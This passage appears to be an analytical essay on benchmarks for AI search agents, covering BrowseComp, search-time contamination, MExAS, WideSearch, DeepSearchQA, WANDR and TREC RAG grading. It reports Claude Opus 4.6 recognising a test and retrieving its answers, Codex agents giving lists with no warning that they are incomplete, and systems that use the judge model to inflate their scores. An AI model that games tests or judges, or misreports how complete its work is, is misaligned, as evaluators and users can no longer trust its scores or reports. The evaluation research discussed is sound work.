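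Budgets matter so much partly because of how the questions were written. Correct answers are easy to recognise, so an agent can test one candidate after another against the clues, and each attempt is another chance to find the right one. Someone who runs the same model with a smaller budget should expect a lower score on questions like these.

Several agents can also divide the work. In Anthropic's multi-agent setup for Opus 4.6, a coordinating agent has no search tools and can only start other agents, each with a context of 200,000 tokens. These agents do the searching and report back. The table shows what multiple agents added for four Claude models:

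| Model | One agent | Multiple agents | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0% | 82.1% | 8.1 |
| Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% | 2.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 4.2 |
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 5.3 |

Using multiple agents cut Mythos 5's share of wrong answers from 12% to 6.7%. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from dividing the work and how much from doing more of it. For Opus 4.6, the coordinator had a limit of 1 million tokens, but the system card doesn't report how many other agents the coordinator started or how many tokens they used in total. A fair test would give one agent the same total token budget as the team.

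The multi-agent scores also shouldn't be compared with single-agent scores from another company. Mythos 5 scores above GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% with multiple agents but below it with one, and OpenAI doesn't state on its page how many agents Astra used.

### What a correct answer shows

An agent that scores 90% on BrowseComp can turn vague clues into useful queries, keep going after many failed searches, and recognise the answer when it appears. These abilities are hard to fake on 1,266 questions, but they mainly concern finding information that exists.

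The score doesn't depend on sources, so an agent can cite a page that doesn't support its answer, or cite nothing, and still get full marks. It can also guess or answer from memory, as o1 must have done for its 9.9%. An agent that checks two clues out of five and then guesses correctly gets the same mark as one that checks all five.

Every BrowseComp question has an answer, so an agent never gains by saying that it found nothing. But if someone asks whether any study has tested a certain drug in children, "I found none" may be the right reply. BrowseComp doesn't measure how often an agent would invent a study instead.

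Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark leaves out much of what users ask for, including long answers and ambiguous requests. They compare it to programming contests, which test a useful skill but don't cover a programmer's whole job. I think the comparison is fair, but BrowseComp is easier than ordinary research in one important way.

 

An agent answering a BrowseComp question can check each candidate answer against the clues in the question. A question about how strong the evidence for a treatment is provides no such clues, so the agent has to judge when it has read enough. MExAS and WideSearch test questions that ask for every item on a list, which raise the same problem.

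### Calibration

BrowseComp asks the agent to state its confidence along with its answer. At launch, the two systems with web access had higher calibration errors than the models without it. Wei and colleagues suggest that browsing may make a model more confident in wrong answers. Consistent with this, Xuan and colleagues later found that search training raised a model's confidence on questions it still got wrong.

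The 91% calibration error for deep research is hard to reconcile with its 51.5% accuracy, though. An agent with that accuracy that always claims to be 100% sure has a calibration error of 48.5%. Another common method, which squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, gives at most about 70% for an overconfident agent. To reach 91%, the agent would have to be very unsure of nearly all its right answers and very sure of nearly all its wrong ones.

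But when Wei and colleagues picked the most confident of the 64 answers to each question, accuracy rose well above that of a single attempt, and this worked better than taking the most common answer. Deep research's confidence was therefore higher on right answers than on wrong ones, and the 91% may reflect a problem in how the team recorded or calculated confidence. This result is more useful to a reader than the 91%, because it means that low stated confidence was a reason to double-check an answer.

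Newer models seem much better calibrated on these questions. GPT-5 had a calibration error of 9.1% on BrowseComp-Plus with the dense retriever. But OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra and the BrowseComp results in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 give only accuracy, so we can't tell from the published scores whether the best agents report lower confidence when their answers are wrong.

### Finding the test on the web

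An agent searching the live web may also find the benchmark itself. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) uses "acquired" contamination to mean that the model gets the correct answers during the test, through search, tools or files. Cleaning the training data can't prevent this, because it depends on what the agent does during the run.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three degrees of contamination in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. In the mildest, search results point to the benchmark's own files or to exam sites. In the second, the agent retrieves the text of the question or its source, but not the answer. In the most serious, it retrieves the question and answer together. The researchers ran Tongyi-DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions, whose answers are widely available on exam preparation sites.

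On MedMCQA, the agent retrieved the answer to 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. On MedXpertQA, a newer set, it did so for 23 of 2,450. The agent was right on 97.5% of the MedMCQA questions where it retrieved the answer without the other question text that the detector looked for, and on 84.4% of those where only the search results showed signs of the benchmark.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%, but the evidence for that figure is weak. The figure matches the difference between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and its accuracy on those with no sign of a leak. The agent retrieved the answer to only three of the 149, which could add at most two points. The comparison is also valid only if the two groups are equally hard. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did better on the questions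 with no sign of a leak, probably because easy questions need less searching, which gives the agent fewer chances to find a leak.

### The Opus 4.6 case

BrowseComp's answers have leaked too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (March 2026) explains that they appear in academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, where an agent can come across them during an ordinary search. Opus 4.6 did so in some of its runs. In two others, it recognised that it was taking a test, worked out which one, and obtained the answers.

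Agents can also leave traces of their searches on the web. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* describes shopping sites that automatically create a lasting web page for each search query, even when no product matches. A later agent may find such a page and learn what an earlier one was looking for.

Anthropic reviewed the runs again with a better detection method and corrected the scores. Anthropic made similar corrections for Claude Sonnet 4.6:

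| Run | Flagged answers | What Anthropic did | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 | Marked them wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, multiple agents | 11 | Reran them without the leaks; 8 still correct | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 | Marked them wrong | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, multiple agents | 11 | Reran them without the leaks; 5 still correct | 82.62% | 82.07% |

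Both Opus 4.6 scores fell by 0.24 points, or three questions, but the corrections aren't equivalent. Marking an answer wrong assumes that the agent couldn't have found it without the leak, and a rerun tests that assumption. If Anthropic had marked all 11 multi-agent answers wrong, the multi-agent score would have dropped by 0.87 points, to 85.94%. Anthropic also rechecked only the best single-agent configuration, so the scores at lower token limits may still include leaked answers.

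### Why a quarter of a point can matter

A correction of 0.24 points doesn't change the conclusion that Opus 4.6 was good at BrowseComp, but small corrections matter more when companies compare leading models. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5 by 0.7 points, about the size of the single-agent correction for Sonnet 4.6. If one company reviews its runs more strictly than another, that could decide which model comes first.

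Leaks may also be concentrated in the hardest questions. In the reruns, Opus 4.6 got 73% of the flagged questions right and Sonnet 4.6 got 45%, both below their overall scores. Each group had only 11 questions, but the pattern makes sense, since an agent that can't find an answer keeps searching and has more chances to run into a leak. An agent that scores 91.5% has about 108 questions left to get right, so a few leaks could account for a noticeable part of any further gains.

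The correction also measures only the effect on the score. *Glasseek* (2026) describes a run in which an agent found a public notice correcting the answer to the BrowseComp question it was working on, read it, and was still marked wrong. The run did not inflate accuracy, but the agent used information about the test instead of evidence about the question. *Glasseek* therefore recommends judging this behaviour separately from the score.

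Models may also become more likely to recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its behavioural audits, up from 32% for Opus 5. Those audits test conduct in made-up situations, so the percentages don't carry over to BrowseComp, where Anthropic reported two cases in 1,266 questions.

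### Keeping the answers out of reach

A blocklist stops the agent from searching for or opening pages known to contain answers. It is easy to apply and prevents the leak before it affects the run, but someone has to find each page first, and new ones keep appearing. Blocking whole sites would catch more of them but would also remove legitimate evidence. Some answers leak through academic papers, for example, but an agent can hardly answer the EMNLP question without access to such papers.

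Reviewing the runs can catch what a blocklist misses. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every run and flag possible leaks, and people checked the flagged ones. An improved version later found three cases the first had missed. Wang and colleagues' detector found 83.3% of the leaks that people had identified in one set of questions. Review also requires complete logs, and outsiders can't repeat it unless the company publishes them. When a review finds a leak, rerunning the question without the leaked page gives a fairer score than marking the answer wrong.

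Private questions keep the answers off the public web, at least at first, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes. BrowseComp shows why such checks matter. When Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus, they had to drop about a third of BrowseComp's questions because they couldn't assemble adequate evidence for them. Private questions also don't stay private, since every test on the live web sends parts of them to a search engine. Their owners have to replace them from time to time, which makes old and new scores harder to compare.

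A fixed corpus gives the strongest protection against leaks through search, if the corpus is clean and the agent has no other way onto the internet. But it doesn't test search on the live web, which BrowseComp was designed to test. GPT-5 was less accurate on the live web than on the same questions in BrowseComp-Plus, so a lab that wants to know how its agent will perform for users still needs to run a live test, review the runs and publish the logs.

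## MExAS and WideSearch: finding every item on a list

If an agent is asked to find every court case that applied a certain rule, it can check each case it finds, but it can't tell from those cases whether another one exists. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty as telling "I have not found it yet" apart from "It does not exist".

Because a list can be partly right, benchmarks of this kind mostly use item-level F1, which combines precision and recall.

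### Trading precision for recall

Suppose 50 correct items exist, and an agent has found 30 that are certainly correct and 40 more that each have a 40% chance of being correct. If it returns only the 30, precision is 100%, recall is 60% and F1 is 0.75. If it returns all 70, about 46 will be correct, so precision drops to 66%, recall rises to 92% and F1 rises slightly, to 0.77. A lawyer who will read every case anyway would prefer the longer list, since a wrong entry takes only a few minutes to rule out and a missing one may never be found. But someone who plans to publish the list unchecked would prefer the shorter one.

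With $c$ correct items among $s$ returned, and $g$ items in the reference list, F1 equals $2c/(s+g)$. Adding one more candidate, with probability $p$ of being right, raises the expected F1 whenever

$$p>\frac{c}{s+g}=\frac{F_1}{2}$$

An agent with an F1 of 0.75 therefore gains by adding any item with more than a 37.5% chance of being right, so F1 rewards including some items that are probably wrong. Gupta and colleagues note that F1 penalises agents for returning large numbers of guesses, which is true when the guesses are wild.

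For this reason, precision and recall are more informative when reported separately. *Characterizing Deep Research* (2025) gives both for three commercial systems. These are the results from mid-2025 on tasks about prior art, meaning earlier work that resembles a given idea:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 69.4% | 46.3% | 53.9% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 68.9% | 33.9% | 41.9% |
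| Gemini Deep Research | 10.6% | 9.6% | 8.2% |

Items on OpenAI's and Perplexity's lists were about equally likely to be right, but OpenAI's system found considerably more of the prior art. Gemini's F1 is lower than both its precision and its recall. This can happen when a benchmark computes F1 for each question and then averages the scores, although the harmonic mean of two numbers is never lower than both. Readers therefore can't work back from a published F1 to the precision and recall behind it.

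### MExAS

*MExAS* (Wolfson, 30 November 2026) tests agents on exhaustive search over ten fixed corpora in fact-checking, programming, law and medicine. The agents run in two coding harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

The *MExAS* corpora hold about 494,000 documents in total, according to the Cognitive Computation Group's dataset page. The smallest has 4,680 documents and the largest has 291,000. Reading everything is impractical even in some of the smaller corpora. For example, biodex has 7,110 documents, the longest of which has more than 90,000 characters.

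Each document has an "answer_to" field, which holds a list that can be empty. A scorer can use labels like these to assemble the answer set for a question, but the set is only as complete as the labels. Several of the corpora share their names with older labelled datasets, such as CUAD, a collection of contracts in which lawyers marked important clauses. If MExAS takes its answers from the older labels, it also inherits any gaps in them.

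The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5 as its model, reached an F1 of 64.4%. Its average precision and average recall must therefore each be at least 47.5%, the value one would need if the other were perfect. The same F1 could come from a list that has no wrong items but misses more than half of the answers, or from a complete list in which more than half of the items are wrong. A doctor looking for every treatment option would need to search further with the first list and remove errors from the second.

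### Lists that don't admit gaps

Wolfson also found that Codex agents' final answers rarely included a warning that the results might be incomplete, even when the agents had reviewed less than 50% of the corpus. Wolfson calls this misleading, and I think that's fair, since most readers who get a list without a warning will assume that the agent looked everywhere.

An agent can review less than half of a corpus and still find every relevant document. For example, a coding agent can search every file for a phrase and open only the matches, which works if all the relevant documents use that phrase. But a legal case can depend on a rule without using its usual name, and an agent that has only searched for the name can't rule out having missed such cases. The low F1 scores suggest that a warning would often have been justified. The finding concerns Codex agents, so it isn't evidence that agents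 in other harnesses give adequate warnings.

A list would be more useful if the agent stated how many documents it opened, which phrases it used to search the rest, and which part it never checked. Putting the same warning at the end of every list would help little, because the reader still couldn't tell which lists to double-check.

F1 doesn't reward agents for warning that a list may be incomplete, since the list gets the same score with or without a warning. On questions with a single answer, DeepSearchQA groups claims that no answer exists with wrong answers. Evaluators who want to know whether agents report gaps have to measure that separately, as Wolfson did.

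### Scoring a table

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) asks agents to fill in whole tables by searching the live web. Its 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, are based on questions from real users. One task asks for the date, name, country, city and venue of every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, and the correct table has 533 rows.

Wong and colleagues describe such tasks as ones a person could do if there weren't so much to do. The agent has to find every row that belongs in the table and fill in each column. A scoring program matches the agent's rows to the reference rows using a column that identifies them, which is the date in the concert task. It computes three scores. Item F1 counts individual cells, row F1 counts rows in which every cell is right, and the success rate counts only tables with no errors.

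Suppose the correct table has five concerts and three columns, and an agent returns this:

| Concert | Date | City | Venue | Whole row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | right | right |
| 3 | right | right | right | right |
| 4 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | missing | missing | missing | missing |

The agent returned 12 cells, 11 of them correct, and the reference has 15, so item F1 is 22/27, or 0.81. Three of the agent's four rows are correct and the reference has five rows, so row F1 is 6/9, or 0.67, and the table as a whole fails.

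The gap widens as tables grow. If each cell has the same chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect table is that probability multiplied by itself once for every cell:

| Chance that a cell is right | Perfect table of 100 cells | Perfect concert table (2,665 cells) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | below 0.1% |
| 99% | 37% | below 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 7% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 77% |

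In practice, errors cluster because an agent that misses a concert loses all five cells at once. Perfect tables are therefore more common than this calculation implies, but the basic pattern still holds.

### WideSearch results

At launch, most systems had success rates near zero, and the best, a team of agents, completed 5.1% of the tables. Item F1 could approach 80% with enough retries. Wong and colleagues conclude that the agents could find individual facts but couldn't assemble a complete table without errors. They trace the failures to incomplete planning, giving up on a failed search instead of adjusting it, and misusing retrieved evidence.

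Thirty people working alone on 100 of the tasks succeeded only 20% of the time. Several people who checked one another's work could get close to 100%, given enough time. A 5% success rate therefore doesn't mean the agents were useless, since a careful person working alone would also have produced a flawed table four times out of five.

*DeepWideSearch* (2025) made the tasks harder by combining large tables with questions that take several steps of reasoning. Agents averaged a success rate of 2.39%.

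OpenRouter, which sells access to many models, has a *WideSearch* page that covers newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. It keeps the model fixed and varies the search engine, request format and search budget, so that differences in score reflect the search setup.

The number of attempts also matters. *WideSeek-R1* (2026), which trains teams of agents for these tasks, runs each question four times, uses GPT-4.1 as the judge, and reports both the average F1 and the best of the four. The average is the better guide for users, who have no answer key and so can't tell which of four tables is best.

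Some of the item score may also come from memory. Wong and colleagues discarded a question if any model could answer it completely and correctly without searching. Few models could recall 533 concerts without an error, so the filter keeps questions even when a model remembers most of the table. Partial recall has little effect on the success rate but could raise item F1.

### DeepSearchQA

DeepSearchQA comes from Google DeepMind and other Google teams. It has 900 questions in 17 fields, some with one answer and some with a list. In a typical question, the agent must find all countries with between 1 and 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023.

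As well as F1, Gupta and colleagues sort the responses into four categories:

- **Fully correct:** the agent returned every correct item and nothing else.
- **Fully incorrect:** it returned no correct item.
- **Partially correct:** it missed at least one correct item but found others, possibly with errors among them.
- **Correct with extraneous answers:** it found everything but added wrong items.

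The last category covers what Gupta and colleagues call hedging. For example, an agent hedges if it answers "Brazil and Italy", the two finalists, when asked who won the 1994 World Cup. DeepSearchQA counts this answer as a failure. On list questions, Gupta and colleagues found both hedging and the opposite problem, stopping the search too early.

Three reviewers researched each question without seeing the proposed answer. The team then compared the reviewers' answers with the proposed one, settled disagreements and dropped ambiguous questions. This is a stronger check than having someone confirm a finished list, because a person who sees the list first may not look for missing items.

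As on BrowseComp, a guessed item gets full credit, and the harness affects the result. In Anthropic's guide *Reproduce Claude's agentic search benchmark scores in the Messages API*, Li (2026) explains that settings with no effect in short conversations become important once an agent makes more than 30 tool calls. Li says this is a common reason outsiders get lower DeepSearchQA scores than Anthropic publishes.

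### Answers that change, and WANDR

A list that was complete last year may not be complete today. WideSearch therefore uses questions whose answers should stay fixed, such as questions about past concerts. DeepSearchQA ties its questions to a date or a particular source, such as the 2020 census. Neither method is perfect, since statistical agencies sometimes revise figures for past years, but both make a fixed answer key usable for longer. Both methods also exclude many of the lists people ask for, such as all current job openings of a certain kind.

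Perplexity's WANDR benchmark uses the live pages instead. According to gmagazine, the name stands for "Wide ANd Deep Research", and the benchmark has 500 data-collection tasks for knowledge work. The code repository, *WANDR*, lists the skills involved, including finding many entities, telling similar ones apart and backing each answer with evidence.

Video Highlight's *The Most Brutal AI Benchmark Ever Made*, a summary of a short video, describes the grading. A grader reopens every cited page and checks each claim against it instead of using a fixed answer key, so the correct answers can change as the web does. The tasks call for 170,495 records, about 340 per task on average. Perplexity's agent scored 0.36, Anthropic's about 0.25 and all others below 0.13. Even the top agent got full credit for only one in seven of the records a task needed, and up to 68% of cited pages didn't support the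 claims they were cited for. These figures are second-hand, and Perplexity both built the benchmark and came first on it, so independent runs would be stronger evidence.

Reopening pages tests citation support, which WideSearch and DeepSearchQA do not score. It works well for precision because a grader can check each record on its own, but it can't show which records are missing. To measure anything like recall, the grader still needs an estimate of how many records each task should produce.

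### When nobody knows the full list

Benchmarks on the open web measure recall against the items their builders found, and that list may be incomplete. Wu, Wen and colleagues point out in *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* that this penalises models for finding correct items the builders missed. Suppose 50 correct items exist and the builders found 40. An agent that returns the same 40 gets an F1 of 1, although its true recall is 80%. An agent that returns all 50 gets a lower F1 of 0.89, because the 10 extra items count as errors and reduce its measured precision to 80%.

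WideSearch is especially vulnerable to this, because one error in a reference table makes a perfect answer fail. A single annotator made the first version of each table, and individuals in the human study seldom produced a perfect one. Before accepting a task, Wong and colleagues had both experts and the scoring program grade an agent's answer, and they revised the task if the two agreed less than 95% of the time. This check mainly tests the program, although an expert might notice a missing row. The near-perfect results from groups of people are better evidence that most of the tables are correct.

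Comparing independent searches can help estimate roughly how many items are missing. If two people each find 40 items, and 32 are on both lists, each person has found 80% of the other's items. If the searches were independent, each person also found about 80% of all the items, so the total is about 50. In practice, both people use the same search engines and miss the same obscure pages, so the true total is probably higher.

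Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by constructing artificial tasks based on hashes. A hash is a value that a program computes from an item, and nobody can predict it without doing the computation. A task might ask for every item in a collection whose hash meets some condition. The agent can't guess the answer or find it with a search engine, so it has to go through the whole collection, while the grader can produce the complete answer with little computation. Recall can then be measured exactly, but the test measures only thoroughness. An agent could do well on it and still fail to recognise a relevant court case because the judge used unfamiliar wording.

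## The TREC RAG track: human assessors score ranking, content and citations

Many requests have neither a short answer nor a countable list. Someone who asks how sport affects society wants a few paragraphs that cover the main points and cite their sources. In 2025, assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) graded answers of this kind at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST organises. Research groups submit their systems' output to TREC's tracks, each of which has its own documents and requests. TREC ranks the submissions but names no winner, and it prohibits groups from using their results in advertising.

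The RAG track is named after retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer from documents found by a retriever. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the track's second edition, which received more than 150 submissions. Participants worked with 105 requests of two or three sentences each and a fixed collection of segments from web pages. Their systems had to answer each request in at most 400 words and link each sentence to the segments that supported it. Some systems were search agents, and others followed a fixed sequence of steps.

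Four tasks test different parts of the process. A "run" is one system's output for the whole set of requests.

| Task | What the system works from | What it returns | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The whole collection | A ranked list of 100 segments | 46 |
| Augmented generation | A ranked list from the organisers | An answer with citations | 25 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | The whole collection | An answer with citations | 51 |
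| Relevance judgment | Individual segments | A grade from 0 to 4 for each | 36 |

In the second task every system has the same documents, so differences in score come from the writing. A team that also enters the third task can see how much its own retriever helps or hurts. Human grading is expensive, so NIST's assessors covered only 22 of the 105 requests and checked citations for 17. They chose the 22 requests by preference.

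### Grading documents by sub-question

In one request, the user wants to know about sport's effect on society, especially athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business. The user also wants to know how equipment, training and mindset change athletes and the popularity of different sports. The organisers generated the request automatically from a cluster of search queries, including "Are professional athletes overpaid?" Two versions of GPT-4.1 then split the request into nine sub-questions, and people reviewed the list.

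Assessors grade a segment by how many of these sub-questions it answers. An unrelated segment gets 0, and one that is on topic but answers none of them gets 1. A segment gets 2 for answering one sub-question, 3 for two or three, and 4 for four or more. For example, a segment that describes sport as a mirror of society got a 2, and one that touches on scholarships, racial integration and television money got a 4.

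These grades determine nDCG over the top 30 results. The scale rewards breadth, so a segment that covers only athletes' pay can't get more than a 2, however thorough it is. A high score therefore shows that a retriever finds overviews, but an agent may also need a detailed source on a single point.

### Counting nuggets

The track scores an answer's content by counting its nuggets, or key facts. Several language models extract candidate nuggets from the relevant segments, and GPT-4.1 merges the lists. Each nugget is either "vital" (a full answer needs it) or "okay" (useful but optional). NIST's assessors then rewrite unclear nuggets, split complicated ones, correct their importance and match each one to a sub-question. Finally, the assessors read each answer and mark whether it supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all.

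Upadhyay and colleagues show five nuggets for the sports request, with the marks for one answer:

| Nugget | Importance | Sub-question | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes' pay is very unequal and controversial | Vital | Pay | Fully |
| Events such as the Olympics foster national pride | Vital | Culture | Partly |
| Business interests shape pay, media rights and management | Vital | Business | Partly |
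| Sport builds social cohesion and community identity | Okay | Society | Fully |
| Major leagues profit most from broadcasting, sponsors and merchandise | Okay | Business | No |

The main measure, the strict vital score, ignores okay nuggets and gives nothing for partial matches:

$$\text{strict vital score}=\frac{\text{vital nuggets fully present in the answer}}{\text{all vital nuggets}}$$

If these five nuggets were the whole list, the answer would score 1/3, or 2/3 with half credit for partial matches. A second measure, sub-question coverage, is the share of sub-questions with at least one nugget fully present. Here it is two of four, or 0.5.

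Neither measure depends on citations. A language model could write that athletes' pay is unequal and controversial without opening a document. In RAGTIME, a separate TREC track where systems write reports from documents in several languages, a nugget counts only if the documents cited for its sentence also support that sentence, according to *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026).

### Checking each sentence against its citation

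In the RAG track, citations have their own score. An assessor compares each sentence with the first segment it cites and gives it a weight $s_i$ of 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support or 0 for no support. A sentence without a citation gets 0. The track then computes two averages:

$$\text{weighted precision}=\frac{\sum_i s_i}{\text{sentences with a citation}},\qquad \text{weighted recall}=\frac{\sum_i s_i}{\text{all sentences}}$$

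Suppose an answer has three sentences, one with partial support, one with full support and one without a citation. Its weighted precision is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and its weighted recall is 1.5/3, or 0.5.

Because assessors read only the first citation, a sentence that correctly combines facts from two segments gets partial support at best. The rule for sentences without citations also penalizes answers that admit gaps. A sentence like "I found nothing on how mindset affects popularity" has no segment to cite, so it lowers weighted recall.

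A sentence can be fully supported by its citation without being useful. Upadhyay and colleagues give an example of each level of support from the sports request. A sentence about COVID-19 disrupting training had no support in the cited segment, and one about Jackie Robinson's continuing influence had partial support. The sentence with full support stated that sport's effect on society includes pay, inclusion, culture and business, which adds little to the user's own request.

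### The leading scores

A run called 4method_merge, from a team at the University of Tokyo and Hitotsubashi University, came first in retrieval with an nDCG of 0.693. The plain BM25 runs scored 0.347. People graded the content of 20 answer runs, including these six:

| Run | Strict vital score | Sub-question coverage | Weighted citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
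| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| combined | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| KG-AG-1 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| no-llm-refined | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

Across all 20 runs, the rank correlation between the strict vital score and citation precision is about zero, so neither score can replace the other. The run with the best content had one of the weaker citation scores, and the run with the best citations had the worst content of the 20.

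In NIST's *Proceedings* (2025), the team describes no-llm-refined as a baseline that strings retrieved text together and then rewrites it. Sentences that stay close to their source are easy to support but may not answer the request, which explains the run's extreme scores. The trade-off was less steep when the same team added the rewriting step to its main system. Citation precision rose from 0.58 to 0.69, while the strict vital score fell from 0.21 to 0.18.

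The top content scores are too close to separate with only 22 requests. Even the best run fully stated fewer than 40% of the vital nuggets, and its citations often provided incomplete support or none. These systems are from 2025 and many used GPT-4.1, so current agents may do considerably better.

### Did the best rankers write the best answers?

The Tokyo team's answers aren't among the 20 that people graded for content. The team's best run had a strict vital score of 0.49, just behind the two leaders at 0.50, when GPT-4.1 matched the answers to nuggets that people had edited. The team also submitted answers written from the organisers' ranked list, and these scored 0.48. The organisers' retrieval run had an nDCG of 0.646, so a better ranking brought almost no gain in content.

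MIT Lincoln Laboratory's runs allow a more controlled comparison. The team removed parts of its retrieval pipeline, one of which splits the request into smaller queries and another of which reorders the results. Matching its retrieval runs to its answer runs by name gives these scores, again with GPT-4.1 matching the nuggets:

| Pipeline | nDCG@30 | Strict vital score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.625 | 0.47 |
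| Without splitting the request | 0.611 | 0.50 |
| Without reordering | 0.605 | 0.48 |
| Without either | 0.596 | 0.44 |

The pipeline with the lowest nDCG also produced the weakest answers, but the one with the highest nDCG came third for answer quality. The differences are small enough to be due to chance. As with BRIGHT-Pro, a slightly better ranking score is a poor reason to expect better answers. A system with a weak ranked list can also still produce good answers. The retrieval version of the "combined" run came 27th of 46, but its answers came fourth of the 20 that people graded. The ranked list the team submitted may differ from the documents its system used for writing, so this is weaker evidence than the MIT comparison.

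### How well automatic grading agrees with people

The organisers graded everything a second time with language models. They compare two rankings of systems using Kendall's τ, the share of system pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship, and 0.8 means about one pair in ten is reversed.

GPT-4.1 gave all 20 runs higher content scores than the assessors did, by 0.03 to 0.16, but ranked them similarly. In the published scores, 14 of the 190 pairs of runs are in opposite orders, which gives a τ of about 0.84. When models also wrote the nuggets and graded the documents without human help, τ was about 0.82. Upadhyay and colleagues found much more scatter in the scores for individual requests, so automatic grading is better for comparing systems than for judging a particular answer.

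Earlier and related tracks had similar results. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) reports that τ in the 2024 RAG track was about 0.8 for citation support and between 0.727 and 0.901 for nuggets, depending on how much people contributed to the reference grades. In DRAGUN, a 2025 track on judging whether news articles are trustworthy, τ was 0.872 for reports but only 0.678 for lists of questions readers should investigate.

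gpt-oss-120B also gave citations higher scores than the human assessors did, and it could badly misplace individual runs. One run had a weighted precision of 0.49 from the assessors and 0.80 from the model, which moved it from 21st place to sixth.

Human and automatic grades agreed much less on single documents. The best entry in the relevance judgment task matched the assessors' grades for 34% of segments. Its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.21, where 1 would be perfect. Another entry matched 32% of the grades with a kappa of zero, a result a system could get by giving nearly every segment the same common grade. Yet human and automatic grading ranked the retrieval runs very similarly, with the same ten runs in the top ten and the same two runs in first and second place.

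Rankings of systems can agree even when individual grades differ, because grading errors average out over many documents as long as they don't favour particular systems. A system that uses the judge model to choose its documents or sentences breaks this condition, because it selects items that the judge overrates.

### When a retriever uses the relevance judge

After the 2024 track, its organisers reported a τ of 0.89 between human grades and those of UMBRELA, an openly available tool that prompts a language model to grade relevance. They concluded that such grades could replace human ones. Clarke and Dietz disagreed in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2024). They argue that grading relevance is the same kind of task as ranking documents, so a system can use the grader as its own last step.

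Clarke's team at Waterloo had tried something close to this in the 2024 track. It pooled the top documents from 15 preliminary runs, then had GPT-4o grade them and compare the best ones in pairs. The resulting run came fifth under automatic grading and 28th under human grading.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if everyone did this. They took all the submitted rankings, reordered each one by UMBRELA's grades, and scored them with the same grades. These are the values of τ between automatic and human scores:

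| Runs compared | As submitted | After reordering with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

On a like-for-like comparison, agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Later accounts give the fall as 0.89 to 0.63, but the 0.89 covers all 75 runs, including some very weak ones that any method would put last. Among the top 20 runs, agreement was already poor before any system used the judge, and reordering made it only slightly worse. Researchers therefore have reason to distrust automatic grades when trying to show that a new system beats the best existing ones, even if no system uses the judge.

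The scores themselves also became misleading. After reordering, twelve runs had an automatic nDCG above 0.95 but scored between 0.68 and 0.72 against human grades. Some of the fall in τ, however, may have occurred because systems that share the same final step produce similar lists, and small differences between them are hard to rank by any method with only 27 human-graded requests.

Reordering the runs with UMBRELA also consistently improved their scores under human grading. In a separate run, the Waterloo team reordered the organisers' baseline using a language model's relevance grades, which moved it from ninth place to fourth when ranked by human grades. So when a run's automatic score rises, the run can really have improved, but by much less than the score did.

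### Crucible and the answer judge

In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same problem affects the grading of written answers. Their system, Crucible, generates its own nuggets from retrieved documents, looks for sentences that contain them, and assembles those sentences into a cited report. The test used 19 requests from an earlier TREC track, for which people had written all the nuggets without help from a language model. Auto-ARGUE, a grading program that uses a Llama model as its judge, scored the reports.

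The team gave Crucible two kinds of inside information. In one test, Crucible ran each candidate sentence through Auto-ARGUE's own prompts and discarded any that failed. Checking citations this way raised the citation support score by 18% to 20%. In the other, Crucible used the human-written "gold" nuggets instead of its own, which raised nugget recall by 44% to 59%. With both, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on nugget recall, citation support and two measures of how relevant and concise the report was.

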